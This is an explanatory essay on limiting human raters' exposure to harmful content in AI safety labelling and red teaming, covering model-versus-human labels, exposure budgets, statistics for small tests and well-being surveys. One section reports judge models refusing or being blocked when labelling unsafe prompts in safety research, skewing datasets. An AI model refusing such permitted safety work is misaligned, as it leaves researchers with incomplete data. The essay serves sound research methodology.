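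Anthropic has automated much of the role-playing in its tests. Its policy experts describe an imaginary user's personality, aims and tactics, and a Claude model then writes that user's messages to the model under test. In a new test on influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens, people write 16 scenarios that produce 160 conversations, instead of acting out the manipulative conversations themselves. The experts also read transcripts from each area, including child safety and suicide, so some of the reading has moved from crowdworkers to employees.

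Other laboratories combine models and people. According to *Command A* (2025), the Canadian AI company Cohere used its own raters and specialist vendors for safety labels, and used models to vary the style and viewpoint of the examples. Cohere valued close contact with its internal raters because the material could be distressing. Pendse and colleagues found in 2025 that red teaming still depended largely on individuals, because what counts as harmful varies so much with context. They also cite OpenAI's statement that external red teamers need mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

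In academic projects, researchers often read the harmful content themselves. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers spent a combined total of more than 300 hours labelling content that included self-harm, targeted harassment and graphic violence. Split equally, that would have taken each of them at least 50 days at three hours a day, a limit some projects recommend. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) involved milder material, since two of its authors labelled models' refusals instead of harmful answers. They described their exposure as "limited but not eliminated".

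### How closely model labels match people's

Models can now label some kinds of hate well enough to replace most human training labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, while six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 for $416. Classifiers trained on the model's labels did better on a human-labelled test set than those trained on the crowdworkers' labels. But the classifiers trained on the model's labels had over six times as many training examples, so the result doesn't show that each model label was better than a human one.

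GPT-5.2 gave the better results only when it answered the same two questions as the crowdworkers: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. With these questions, it labelled 21.8% of the comments hostile, close to the 21.7% in the human test set. With a single overall question, it labelled 30.2% hostile. Qwen3.5, an openly available Chinese model, labelled 30.6% hostile even with the two questions, and it tended to flag comments about border control and economic competition.

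The crowdworkers made 8,150 judgements, 4,350 of them for the test set. A similar project could have a model label the training data and use people only for the test set, which would cut the amount people have to read by almost half.

Models do much worse in other languages. Of the Bengali social media posts studied for *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people marked 46 as hateful, and the models missed about 37 of those on average, or 79.9%. The exact rate is uncertain with so few posts, but sampling error alone can't explain a failure that large. The models also missed 75% of the sarcastic posts, which suggests that they struggled with implied meanings in general.

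Azime and colleagues found large differences between languages and between models. Nearly half of the specialised safety classifiers they tested had F1 scores at or below 53.1% when judging whether prompts in African languages were safe. F1 combines how many items a model finds with how many of its labels are correct. The best open general-purpose model, which its developers had adapted to African languages, reached 90.6%. Models did much worse at naming the type of harm, and none reached 60% across the ten categories.

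The models often scored lowest on systemic risks, such as sabotage of infrastructure, and on ethical risks. Other categories are more likely to drive human raters away. A developer might therefore cover more by using both people and models than by using either alone, provided the people worked on the categories where the models are weak.

The human labels in *AfriGuard* suggest that its model-written prompts may be unusually clear-cut. The native speakers' agreement on whether prompts were safe was 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The German crowdworkers' agreement on real comments was 0.43. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Azime and colleagues had asked raters with low agreement to review their work. But Grok 3 wrote each prompt to be either safe or unsafe, while real users often write things that are hard to classify. A model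 that does well on Grok 3's prompts may therefore do worse on real ones.

### When the model refuses to read

A model can refuse to handle harmful material, as a human rater can. Azime and colleagues tried three models while choosing one to judge how well other models had answered their prompts. The table gives the share of judgements that failed or that the provider blocked, even after up to three retries.

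| Judge | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages | Safe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

These refusals affect a dataset the same way skipping by human raters does. If Claude Fable 5 had been given 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe prompts in African languages, it would have judged about 892 of the safe ones and 292 of the unsafe ones. Unsafe prompts would have fallen from half of the dataset to about a quarter. The published rates aren't broken down by harm category, so it is unclear whether the most severe prompts were also the most likely to be missing.

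Writing harmful scenarios caused the same difficulty. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 partly because other models' safety mechanisms sometimes blocked writing about sensitive topics, but refusals still left some prompts out of the final dataset. The researchers avoided most of the gap by choosing permissive models, but their data depends heavily on one model's knowledge of ten languages and the countries where people speak them.

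Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safeguards, and uses one as the attacker in some cybersecurity tests. Large laboratories could use such versions to label severe content without refusals. Most outside researchers have to use public models, and if those refuse to label an item, either a person labels it or it is left out of the dataset. Refusals are easier to fix than wrong labels because they can be counted. A project should record each refusal by harm category and let a person choose whether to take over the item.

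### Does automation leave people with the worst material?

Qian and colleagues warn that automation can leave people with a more disturbing mixture of content. In the example of the 10,000 messages, the classifier reduces total exposure but raises the harmful share of what people read from 10% to 30%. If the employer then cuts the team to a tenth of its size, each remaining rater reads as many messages as before, but three times as many of them are harmful.

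The employer could instead keep the whole team and give everyone a tenth of the reading. The amount of harmful material each person sees would then fall by 70%. Classifier triage protects raters only if the employer uses some of the time saved to shorten their exposure, and a contractor that bills by the item has little reason to do so.

Reading only the items a classifier scores as uncertain may also spare raters some of the worst content, since a plain death threat usually gets a confident score and a sarcastic remark an uncertain one. OpenAI's raters didn't have this protection, because the team deliberately sent them high-scoring items as well. Ambiguous messages can still strain raters, who may have to read one several times and imagine what the writer meant.

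Choosing uncertain items may not be worthwhile. Hakimi and colleagues first had a model remove comments that weren't about immigration, then compared several ways of choosing what to label next, including by uncertainty. None was reliably better than random choice. In OpenAI's experiment, targeted selection did work better than random choice, probably because harmful messages were so rare in its traffic. Once a first filter has made harmful items reasonably common, a project could choose at random and give its raters a more ordinary mixture without losing much.

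### Mistakes that the test repeats

Missed content is harder to notice when models replace people in labelling both the training and test data. Suppose a Bengali dataset contains 1,000 hateful comments, and a model judge recognises only 201 of them, the rate implied by *MultiSoc-4D*. A developer trains a detector on the judge's labels, and it finds 190 of those 201 comments but none of the others. If the judge also labelled the test set, the detector appears to find 95% of hateful comments when it actually finds 19%.

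The same thing can happen if the judge learned from a dataset with a gap. DeepMind had only a few dozen examples of sexual aggression for Sparrow. A judge trained on those would learn to recognize only a narrow range of the harm, and a question writer that imitated them would rarely produce a question outside that range. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a biased question writer leaves some subjects out and that a biased classifier misses failures. They suggest generating a very large number of questions, asking for neglected subjects by name and lowering the score at which the classifier flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more failures but gives people more false alarms to read.

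*AfriGuard* is partly open to this objection. Its training and test sets contain different scenarios, but Grok 3 wrote both. Models that improved after training on the first may have learned something about how Grok writes unsafe prompts as well as about safety. The native speakers could correct Grok's prompts, but they couldn't label kinds of request that it never wrote.

Written principles are a partial answer, because a model that judges by them doesn't need to learn each harm from the project's own examples. It can draw on what its original training data contained about threats or abuse. Many of the 16 principles that Bai and colleagues wrote were general and overlapped, and using more of them made no significant difference to the harmlessness scores. This suggests the model had already learned a good deal about what counts as harmful.

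The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, though, because the scores came from a reward model trained on human harm labels, and Anthropic's red-teaming data covered topics unevenly. If the reward model was trained on few examples of self-harm, it could hardly detect whether a principle about self-harm had helped. The crowdworkers' comparisons were a more independent test, but the main results are overall scores, which could hide a weakness in one rare category. General principles also can't teach a model to recognize something it currently misses, such as sarcasm in Bengali, however well they are worded.

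Having experts check small samples is a better safeguard and requires little exposure. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 comments from their test set without seeing the crowdworkers' labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on 88.3% of the comments. Tan and colleagues asked six mental health practitioners to label the same 30 cases, for a total of 180 readings. They then adjusted an automated judge to imitate each practitioner and applied all six versions to about 10,000 prompts. Human practitioners would have needed about 60,000 readings to do the same.

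Imitating each practitioner separately also preserved some of their disagreement. On average, two practitioners of the same type shared only about half of the labels that either had chosen. For the same chatbot, the share of answers that matched a peer supporter's recommendations ranged from 65% to 90%, depending on the judge. A single automated judge would have given one figure instead of that range. Thirty cases are still very few for learning how someone thinks about suicide, and Tan and colleagues found that their judges reproduced the disagreement only in part.

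A small sample labelled by experts can expose a large error. If a judge misses 80% of hateful comments, and a native speaker independently identifies 20 of them, the chance that the judge misses ten or fewer is about 0.3%. Finer differences need larger samples. The sample also has to include material that the models rejected, because it contains the cases they missed. Hakimi and colleagues checked 500 comments that their first filter had rejected, but they used GPT-5.2 and acknowledged that a human check would have been stronger. Most rejected comments are harmless, so checking them is one of the least upsetting jobs a project can give a rater.

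Before testing begins, people can also supply knowledge that the models lack. Ten experts in Singapore helped Tan and colleagues define their categories and pointed out local youth slang, such as "barcode" for self-harm scars. A model that had not been trained on this usage would not generate a test message containing it, or detect when its own judge had missed one. The experts could explain the slang in a discussion, without reading thousands of messages from people in distress.

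## Dividing a limited exposure budget and checking the result

No matter how much work a project gives to models, people still have to read some harmful material, and the project has to decide how to divide that reading among different harms. A sensible order is to list the harm categories, reuse existing data, run a small pilot, set a budget for each category, and then collect data in rounds, adjusting the budgets as results come in. An auditor can check a finished project against the same steps.

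### Before anyone reads anything new

For each category, the list should record how much damage a failure would do, how many usable examples already exist, and how much the material distresses raters.

Damage is the hardest to score. In *DisaBench*, Kim and colleagues rated three kinds of severity separately: how quickly someone would have to respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. They did this because dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences, and denying someone the vote may put nobody in physical danger. Their four raters ranked the categories almost identically by harmfulness, but one rater's typical score was 2 out of 5 and another's was 4. A project can therefore rely on the ranking of its damage scores more than on the scores themselves.

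Reusing labelled data spares raters the most. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated a labelling project without showing anyone a new comment. They hid the existing labels on Wikipedia comments and tweets, and revealed each one only when their method selected that item. The method started with 20 items and added 50 at a time, choosing those for which the classifier's predictions were least certain. With 20,000 Wikipedia comments, 2,000 of them abusive, the classifier needed 170 labels to reach 90% of the score it achieved with all 20,000. Even if half of those 170 comments were abusive, raters would have read about 85 abusive comments instead of 2,000.

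The task was easy, though. The classifier only had to separate abuse from everything else, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that most of the abuse was explicit. A project that needs to tell veiled threats from sarcasm will probably need many more labels. Someone also has to read a sample of any reused data to check that the old labels fit the new definitions.

A pilot then replaces guesses about distress with measurements. For example, ten raters could each read ten items per category while staff record how the raters feel, how often they skip and how long each item takes. The pilot also shows how many items a rater must open to get one usable example.

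### Dividing 3,000 views

Suppose a project allows 3,000 views of harmful items, counting one view each time a rater opens or writes such an item. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each view produces one labelled example. The figures in this table are invented.

| Category | Damage score | Existing examples | Distress score | Equal division | By need | By need and distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
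| Insults | 1 | 1,500 | 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 400 | 2 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Threats | 3 | 500 | 2 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Sexual aggression | 3 | 100 | 3 | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 200 | 4 | 500 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 3 | 300 | 1 | 500 | 600 | 1,500 |

Equal division is easy to explain, but it spends 500 views on insults, which the project already has plenty of. To divide by need, the project gives each view to the category with the highest value of

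damage score / examples so far

This rule assumes that each new example helps less as examples accumulate, so going from 100 to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. At the start, self-harm scores 4/200 and insults 1/1,500, so a new self-harm example is worth 30 times as much. By the end, every category except insults has 300 examples per point of damage, which gives self-harm 1,200 in total, compared with 700 under equal division.

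Both divisions use 3,000 views, but they don't burden raters equally. Multiplying each category's views by its distress score gives 6,500 points for equal division and 8,200 for division by need, or 26% more. The last column corrects for this by also dividing by distress:

damage score / (distress score × examples so far)

The burden falls to 5,800 points. But self-harm gets 600 examples, fewer than under equal division, even though it has the highest damage score. DeepMind's researchers worried about this pattern with Sparrow, and here a reasonable-looking formula produces it.

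Choosing between the last two columns means deciding how much distress to raters is acceptable to prevent harm to users. A suicidal user who gets a dangerous reply never agreed to take part in anything, while raters can agree to the work, though some need the money too badly to refuse. The scores also include judgements, such as that a failure on self-harm is four times as bad as an insult. A total of distress points doesn't show whether forty people shared the work or four did all of it. The project should write these judgements down and ask raters and people affected by the harms to comment before collection starts.

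Part of the conflict is avoidable, because bad medical advice hardly upsets anyone who reads it and so doesn't belong in an exposure budget. If the project handles those 600 examples separately, it can use the 600 views this frees for other categories or leave them unused. It should also reserve a few views for insults, because slang changes and old examples go out of date.

### Collecting in rounds

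The formula gives only a rough estimate of how fast a model learns. A project could use 600 of its 3,000 views first, retrain the model, test it on each category and then divide the other 2,400 again. If the model has stopped getting better at detecting threats, the views left for that category can go to sexual aggression.

*Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026) used this approach for models that label the parts of an image. It used test results to shift labelling towards difficult and rare categories, while keeping enough examples of categories the model had already learned. The model helped rank individual images only after it had reached a set standard. That precaution makes sense for harmful text too, since a classifier trained on 50 threats is a poor guide to the threats it misses.

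A project should also check the variety within each category. Fifty near-identical death threats would add 50 to a count but teach a model little about threats against a partner or hints that the sender knows where someone lives. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026) tested a way to search for rare categories ten labels at a time, and judged success mainly by how much of the category's diversity it found.

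Results on small tests fluctuate between rounds, so a rise in detection from 60% to 70% on 50 examples means only five more hits and could easily be chance. Distress can also increase because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, items with uncertain classifier scores may also be harder on people. The project should therefore measure distress again in every round.

### What a small test can establish

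Testing uses up exposure as well, since raters have to provoke the finished model and read its replies. The usual 95% margin of error for a violation rate p, measured in n conversations, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a violation rate of 8%, 100 probes give a margin of error of about 5.3 percentage points, and 500 give about 2.4. Five times as many probes therefore reduce the margin by only a little more than half. In the example, 100 probes in each of the six categories would use a fifth of the 3,000 views, and 500 in each would use all of them.

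Even these margins are slightly too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals from the usual formula contained that rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which free software can calculate. For eight violations in 100 probes, the Wilson interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, while the usual formula gives 2.7% to 13.3%. The difference matters most at the upper end, where the usual formula understates how high the violation rate could be.

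The usual formula fails completely when a test finds no violations, because the margin shrinks to zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give an exact upper limit for this case, which they derived for small medical trials:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 30 probes produce no failures, the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of probes, gives 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 probes with no failures.

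All these calculations treat conversations as independent, which they rarely are. If five people hold 20 conversations each, the results partly reflect how good those five are at provoking the model. With a correlation of 0.1 between conversations by the same person, 100 conversations carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Having many people probe a little is therefore better, if all of them get proper support.

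Dividing the budget equally among types of harm works much better for testing than for training. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes an "optimal" division that makes the overall accuracy estimate as precise as possible, and a practical version that approximates it using a pilot. But the overall estimate can be precise even when rare harms are almost untested. Suppose a project has 600 probes, insults make up 60% of harmful conversations and self-harm 2%, and violation rates are similar. The optimal division gives insults 360 probes and self-harm 12. If none of the 12 produces a violation, the true violation rate for self-harm could still be 22%.

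Equal division would give each of the six categories 100 probes. The project can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each category by how common it is, though the estimate may be less precise. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) found that equal division sometimes worked remarkably well for estimating overall accuracy but could also do worse than simple random sampling. This possible loss of precision is usually acceptable in a safety test.

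Error bars in published charts need the same care. In the Sparrow paper, they show 68% intervals unless Glaese and colleagues state otherwise, so 95% intervals would be roughly twice as wide.

### Asking raters how they are

Small numbers limit well-being surveys just as much. In DeepMind's two pilots, only 14 raters thought they had seen harmful language. None reported a greater effect, but with so few people the exact one-sided 95% upper limit is 19%, so the work might still have troubled nearly one in five raters who noticed such language.

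A better survey starts with a baseline. Before their first task, raters answer a few questions about sleep, mood and unwanted memories, or complete a standard questionnaire such as the CORE-10, which Spence and DeMarco gave to moderators. Without one, the project team can't tell whether a rater who sleeps badly in week four also slept badly before starting.

During the work, a comparison question like DeepMind's helps separate the effect of the content from ordinary tiredness, as long as the project reports separately on people who think they saw nothing harmful. The survey of ten feelings by Ganguli and colleagues gives more detail but no comparison with other work, so a project would benefit from using both. Raters who write harmful prompts also need a question about how they feel about what they wrote.

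The software should send the survey automatically, since the survey Anthropic sent by hand got only sporadic replies. Answers given right after a task capture immediate upset, but a rater may only notice the next morning that an image or phrase has stayed with them. A reasonable schedule is a short question after each session, a longer survey every week, and follow-ups one and three months after the work ends, since symptoms can appear late.

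Raters also need space to comment in their own words. One of Sparrow's raters mentioned that a conversation about suicide was sensitive for them, although none of the 23 rules named suicide. A survey with a fixed question for each rule would probably have missed this. Welbl and colleagues also used their survey to ask raters whether they knew what well-being support was available, which reminded them to use it.

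Raters may hide distress if they think their employer can identify them. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) raise this concern about British troops in Iraq in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* They note that people may not admit to symptoms in a questionnaire linked to their name, even if its only purpose is to offer them help. People with mental health problems are also more likely to fear stigma, so a named survey may miss those who most need help. But if answers are fully anonymous, nobody can compare them with a baseline or contact a rater in trouble. As a compromise, an outside clinician could hold the names and give the developer only group results.

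### Why a survey tied to pay understates harm

Suppose the work makes 30 of 100 raters feel worse. Ten of them leave before the survey, and another ten say they are fine because they expect a bad answer to take them off the task and cost them their income. Of the 90 raters who respond, ten report harm, so the project publishes a rate of 11% when the true rate is 30%.

People can also report problems they don't have. *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* reports interviews with officers in the British armed forces, some of whom worried that personnel would hide their symptoms or give misleading answers that suggested problems they didn't have. A rater who gets paid leave for reporting distress has some reason to exaggerate. But an exaggerated report costs the project a few days' wages, whereas hidden distress leaves the rater in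 work that is harming them.

A project can remove most of the pressure by paying for the time the survey takes, whatever the answers, and by guaranteeing the same income to anyone who moves to harmless work. The people who assign tasks shouldn't see individual answers. The project should also offer departing raters a short paid survey and report how many didn't reply. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many people it covered and for how long. A project that reports no harm should answer the same questions.

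### A stopping rule fixed in advance

A team should decide before collection starts which survey results will pause the work, and should set the threshold as a number, because almost any result can seem acceptable once a project is behind schedule. Glaese and colleagues allowed increases in their limits only if raters reported no effect. Read literally, that condition would have ruled out every increase after the first of the 12 complaints. They later reported no substantial effect for "most harm rules", which leaves the effect of the other rules unclear.

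Suppose 20 raters work on one category, and the project pauses it if three or more of them answer "much more" to the comparison question in any week. If each rater has a 5% chance of giving that answer for reasons unrelated to the content, the chance of a false alarm in a given week is about 7.5%. The chance of correctly pausing in the first week is about 96% if the work affects 30% of raters this strongly, and about 79% if it affects 20%.

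Over eight weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm could approach 50%. That is tolerable if a pause means a few days of paid work on harmless material while someone talks to the raters. If a pause would end their contracts, raters have a reason to keep quiet, and the rule will stop working.

Individuals need a separate rule, because one rater with nightmares won't trigger a threshold of three raters. Anyone who reports intrusive memories or asks to stop should be able to move to other work the same day. Someone who isn't responsible for delivering the data should have the authority to apply both rules. After a pause, the project can lower the limits, change the task, or give up the remaining views in that category and record the gap.

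### What to publish

Few dataset papers include any of this. In Wang and colleagues' review of 135 hate speech datasets, only nine papers discussed well-being. That is probably slightly more than 7% of the papers, since some introduced several datasets. Only 14 reported approval or exemption by an ethics board. As the researchers note, raters may have had protections that the papers didn't mention, but other projects can't learn what worked if it goes unreported. The review also found that more recent papers usually address at least some ethical issues.

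Two papers from October 2026 show how current statements describe protections for raters. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had no formal ethics review. Its raters received a content warning, could take breaks or mark a comment as unsure, and could contact the researchers about distressing cases. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports a study that asked raters about their own experiences of marginalisation before they judged possibly hateful posts. The study limited the length of these conversations and didn't press people who gave short answers on sensitive subjects. The paper also argues that projects should count emotional labour as a burden on workers. Such statements are useful, but readers also need to know how often raters used the protections and what is missing from the data as a result.

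For each harm category, a project should publish how many items raters opened, skipped and labelled, with separate counts for severe items, items that broke the rules and items that followed them. It should also publish the stopping rule and every exposure limit, including any changes made during the project. It should report survey results with the exact questions and how many people were invited, how many answered and how many left. If the project used models to label or filter, it should list their refusals in the same table as the raters' skips.

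A project should explain the gaps in its data as well as count them. DeepMind added a note to its published counts for Sparrow, so outsiders can tell that timing and caution both reduced the data on some rules. Anthropic published its red-teaming attacks with a datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about a dataset. Anthropic answered "No" to the question of whether any information is missing from individual records. That answer can be correct for a dataset with hardly any conversations about self-harm, so a project should add a question about missing subjects.

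A project has reasons to withhold some details. With four raters, a table of distress by category could reveal who found what upsetting. Kim and colleagues withheld individual labels to protect their raters' privacy. A precise list of a model's weakest categories could also help people misuse the model. In both cases, the project can publish broader groups or ranges and give the full figures to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement.
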